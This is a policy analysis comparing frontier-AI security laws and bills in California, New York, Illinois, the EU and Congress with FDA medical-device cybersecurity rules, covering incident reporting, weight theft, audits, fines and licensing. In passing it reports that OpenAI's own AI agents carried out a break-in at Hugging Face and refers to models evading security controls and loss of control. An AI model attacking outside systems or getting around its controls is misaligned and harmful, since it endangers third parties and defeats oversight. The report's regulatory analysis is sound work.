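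Signatories report a model's risks and safeguards to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release the model, but they do not have to wait for an answer. The Commission can later demand information, run its own tests on the model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. This reverses the order at the FDA, which reviews a manufacturer's submission before the device can be sold.

### Three state laws

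California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework", including how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer writes the framework, so it can reduce its risk of a fine by promising little. The False Claims Act has the same weakness when used against device manufacturers.

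New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists all three states' laws as enacted. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a stronger version, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Illinois's law also requires independent audits.

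All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but their definition covers theft poorly. In California, unauthorized copying of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state laws with a federal draft, notes that all three tie the term to actual harm in this way. The FDA's definition of uncontrolled risk has the same limit, but device law concerns products that can injure someone directly. If a thief copied a model's weights and kept them secret, the developer would probably have nothing to report to the state.

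### Voluntary review and export licenses

In early June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government a model before release, so that officials can assess its dangers to national security. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

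Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department began requiring a license for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs an export license for a particular item. Mills calls this the first use of export controls directly on model weights. This is imprecise, because the letter restricted access to a hosted service and Anthropic's customers never received the weights. The department had written an export rule for weights in January 2025 but withdrew it before companies had to comply.

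Export control gave the government a power like the FDA's to keep a product off the market, but without the FDA's published criteria, review deadlines or list of required evidence. In August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the standards for judging a model's risk to national security. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Gillibrand's office, called those standards "opaque."

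The administration then turned to promises from AI companies, and in late September six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, which centers on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. On December 3 the companies agreed to deadlines, but the accord remains nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). They are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

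An auditor can find problems without legal backing. But a company that dislikes the findings can switch auditors, an option device manufacturers don't have with the FDA.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the audit bill of July 23, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It grew out of a much longer discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act. The draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, and the July bill cut this to 72 hours. Both required large developers to publish a framework and undergo outside audits. The draft required the audits to come from "independent verification organizations", private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. The July bill required only the very largest developers to retain one of these organizations, for ongoing assessment.

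The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) closes the gap in the state definitions by making unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, a reportable incident even if no one is injured. Loss of control of a model is also reportable, so the Hugging Face break-in would very likely have triggered a report. The July bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used the model only internally.

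Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the revised bill with two newer proposals. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models.

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.
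- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It relies on private verification organizations for the testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

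The MONITOR Act most closely resembles FDA approval. The SAFE AI Act goes further than device law by covering models that a company never sells.

A separate draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September would impose a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has a rival set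 of principles and wants the federal government to take part in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Another bill, the American AI Security Act, followed on September 18 and would also impose mandatory requirements, Mills reports.

An unsigned policy outline from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from nuclear regulation instead of the FDA. Federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with safeguards for each level, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. Federal examiners would work inside the companies during model development and test whether safeguards protected each model from theft and misuse. Of the American proposals, only this one explicitly ties the required security to a common scale of danger, an idea close to RAND's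 levels. The outline does not specify what each level requires, which is the hard part.

None of the bills has become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The texts side by side

The first table compares coverage and security evidence. The entries for the FRONTIER Act describe the July version.

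| Text and status in December 2026 | Who is covered | What it asks for on security | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B, in force | Anyone who files a submission for a cyber device | Vulnerability plan, secure processes, patches and an SBOM, filed with the FDA | FDA reviewers, before sale |
| EU AI Act, in force | Providers of models with systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity, with a report to the AI Office under the Code | The AI Office, mostly after release |
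| California SB 53, in force | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for large companies | A published framework that covers protection of weights | State officials, after a violation |
| New York RAISE Act, enacted | Much as in California | Much as in California | State officials, after a violation |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted | Much as in California | Much as in California | Independent auditors and state officials |
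| FRONTIER Act, not passed | As in California, with three tiers by size | A published framework from large developers | Private auditors, which need a federal license to assess the largest companies |
| Senate draft, no text published | Developers of the most advanced models | Proof of reasonable steps, on request | Not settled |
| November 2026 framework, an outline | Developers of the most advanced models | Safeguards set by hazard level | Federal examiners inside the company |

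The second table compares the consequences.

| Text | Can the government refuse release? | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes | None of its own | Set by general device law |
| EU AI Act | No, but it can restrict or withdraw a model later | "Without undue delay" in the Act, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach in the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
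| California SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Only by emergency order | 72 hours | $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order |
| Senate draft | Yes, subject to a court challenge | Not reported | Not reported |
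| November 2026 framework | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Several AI laws and bills allow only 72 hours to report an incident, which is stricter than device law. Device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction to the FDA, and five working days if they must act urgently to protect the public. A short deadline is sensible when a stolen model can spread within days, but the 72 hours start only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, so a 72-hour deadline that started at the break-in would have passed by then.

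The June text of another House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require developers to report near misses, in which a serious danger failed to materialize only by luck, for example because a user lacked the skill to exploit it. Device law similarly requires reports of malfunctions that would probably cause serious harm if they happened again. The bill would give regulators early warnings like the ones OpenAI had in May and June, but it would depend on developers' willingness to say that only luck had prevented harm.

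### Threat models, component lists, patches and disclosure

Most of these laws and bills direct a developer to describe its security, but AI laws mostly omit the specific evidence that Section 524B and the FDA's guidance call for.

| Evidence a device manufacturer supplies | Nearest equivalent in AI law |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The EU Code's security goal, which names the attackers to be stopped |
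| SBOM | EU documentation of a model's design and training data, which does not list the software around it |
| Patches on a justified schedule | None in the state laws, which let the developer set its own schedule |
| Plan for coordinated disclosure | None in the state laws. The EU Code recommends bug bounties |

The EU Code's security goal names the attackers but not their attack routes or the defenses against them, so it is only the start of a threat model. A framework under California's law could contain a complete threat model or a few paragraphs of general assurances.

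The EU's documentation duty covers part of what an AI bill of materials would contain. Developers must record a model's architecture, training process and data, and publish a summary of the training content. A hospital could use the summary to learn something about a model's origins, but could not rely on it to check for a particular poisoned dataset, because it need not name every source.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which is separate from its AI Act, closely resembles Section 524B. It will require manufacturers of connected products to draw up an SBOM, fix vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period and maintain a disclosure policy. Most of these duties apply from December 2027. They would generally cover an AI assistant that a customer installs on a computer, but not a model that customers only visit through a web page. The security of a product's software and the security of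 its model therefore come under different EU laws, although an attacker can exploit weaknesses in either.

These omissions matter less for weights, which nobody outside the company has to patch. For deployed systems, researchers depend on each company's goodwill when there is no disclosure duty, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave found when they compared reporting channels in August. A statute could easily require every frontier developer to maintain an address for reports and answer within a fixed time, since a developer could comply without having a perfect fix.

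OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, proposes wider coverage than Section 524B. It asks governments to require developers, the companies that host models, the businesses that offer them to the public and even users to secure the systems they control. Device law puts nearly every duty on the manufacturer. Hospitals were left to install patches, but Section 524B doesn't require them to do so. Spreading the duty is fairer, although it can let each party blame another. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that there are already established security practices for breaches like those AI has caused. On this view, legislators could require much of the necessary protection without waiting for a science of AI safety.

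### What a violation could cost

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue commits one violation and leaves it uncorrected for 30 days. The maximum fines would differ greatly:

| Law or bill | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| California SB 53, counted as one violation | $1 million |
| Great American AI Act (June draft), $1 million a day | $30 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, no working shutdown system | $60 million |
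| FRONTIER Act (July version), ignoring an emergency order | $300 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ignoring a shutdown order | $600 million |

The Kill Switch Act, the second bill of July 23, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Rep. Lieu's office says the bill would also require incident reports and preserved forensic records. The California figure could be higher because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day.

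A company with $20 billion in revenue earns $1 million about every 26 minutes, so California's fine would hardly affect its decisions. The law also caps the FDA's civil fines for device violations at $1 million for all violations in one proceeding, before adjustments for inflation. Manufacturers still take the FDA seriously because it can refuse them permission to sell a product. An AI law that gives regulators no such power needs much larger fines to have the same effect.

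### The argument over an FDA for AI

In Senate testimony in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license the most capable AI models. Supporters and critics have compared the idea with the FDA ever since.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments that the company must run, combined with a government license that depends on the results. Under this definition, neither an audit of a company's own framework nor a license granted by letter with no required tests is approval regulation.

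Carpenter and Ezell find that the FDA's approach fits frontier AI poorly in several ways. Regulators would struggle to define the product. A drug is the same molecule in every pill, but Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards for every user at once, and a customer can connect the same model to email or to a bank account. The harms are also deeply uncertain because nobody has a list of possible effects to test for. Many parties help build, adapt and deploy a model, so the license holder may not control what goes wrong. Risks can also spread from one system to others. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying the FDA would be a mistake, though they expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to reduce some of these difficulties.

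Defining the product is easier when regulating security than when regulating behavior. A weights file is fixed, and the building that holds it changes slowly. A regulator could approve the data center once and inspect it again after major changes, while the developer continued to revise the model. A deployed assistant is not fixed in this way, which is why the FDA had to create change control plans for AI devices.

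Critics also doubt that a regulator could say what counts as passing. Under the July FRONTIER Act, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), auditors would ask whether a developer's safeguards ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The FDA uses nearly the same test for device safety, but it considers a stated use in a known group of patients and requires clinical evidence. An auditor of a general-purpose model would have to weigh faster programming and better medical research against the chance of an engineered epidemic, and two competent auditors could easily disagree. For theft of model weights, a regulator could set a clearer test, such as whether a skilled team can remove a dummy file from the weights store within three months.

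The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, was more favorable in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It argued that the FDA's influence comes mainly from its control over market entry, which forces companies to produce evidence they would otherwise have no reason to collect. It also observed that the agency's demands helped create the expertise needed to judge that evidence. This is a good answer to the objection that no regulator understands AI well enough. Congress did not require drug companies to prove that their products worked until 1962, and the FDA developed many of its methods after it gained the power to require that proof.

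But the FDA had decades to learn. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year and let it pay technical staff more than ordinary federal salaries, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. CAISI could hire a capable team with that money, though the companies it would supervise can pay far more. The draft also ordered the Government Accountability Office to examine how well companies protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An independent study like that would be useful before a regulator wrote detailed standards.

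The FDA handles thousands of 510(k) submissions a year, while the top tier of the July FRONTIER Act contained roughly five developers, so an AI regulator could keep staff at each one. But a regulator that supervises so few companies depends on them for information, and its staff may expect to work for them later. Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest because the companies pay them. The June draft would also have protected auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited, giving them less reason to be careful. Licensing can address part of this problem, since the government could revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence.

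Requiring approval could also entrench the largest companies. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that a licensing system would concentrate the market, and that reliance on a few models would spread any flaw more widely. Thresholds reduce the burden on small firms. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would cover only the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Section 524B has no exemption for small companies, so a ten-person company must secure its pump just as a multinational must. The device approach is safer for protecting model weights, because a small company's stolen model is as dangerous as an equally capable one from a large company,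 and the small company is probably easier to steal from.

Speed is the most practical objection. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) in 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the manufacturer. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks a frontier model could complete would grow by more than half during a 90-day review. Defenders would be waiting for a better model while attackers used whatever they already had. Slow legislation has the same problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. At AISI's rate, the length of those tasks would have grown about 14-fold by then.

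A regulator could shorten the wait by reviewing the developer's facilities and procedures in advance and reserving the final weeks for testing the model. That would be hard for the FDA, which often first sees a device when the manufacturer submits it, but easier for examiners already working inside a company. Requiring approval only at release would still miss some models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never for sale, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published in November by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on internal deployment and training among the gaps in British law. It also calls for stronger safeguards before irreversible releases, such as the publication of a model's weights. Approval is most valuable before these releases because the regulator has only one chance to prevent harm.

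Opponents say new rules will slow American companies and help foreign competitors. Cybersecurity Dive reported that when the June draft appeared, some Republicans raised general objections about innovation, while Democrats and civil society groups attacked its limits on state laws. The UK committee makes the opposite economic argument, that businesses and the public will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Neither side has much direct evidence from AI. Device law offers a limited comparison. Manufacturers continued to submit products after Section 524B took effect, but nobody knows which products they abandoned.

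AI companies no longer uniformly oppose regulation. Khan (2026), at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June, which would build on state laws. On September 9 the company went further and asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before adjourning. The rules it requested included common testing protocols, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity requirements, incident reporting, monitoring for misaligned behavior, and written notice when a model gets around security controls. OpenAI also wanted alignment evaluations to be a condition of deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The company also backed four California bills, two of which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 8.

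Stanciuc warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI can afford tests and auditors that would strain a new competitor, and a national rule might replace stricter state ones. The request came less than two months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, when Congress was likely to act in some form. Even so, several items on OpenAI's list, such as written notice when a model evades its controls, would have applied to the company's conduct that summer. Lawmakers can judge each proposal by who would write the test and who could refuse a release, and OpenAI's list would allow weak arrangements for both.
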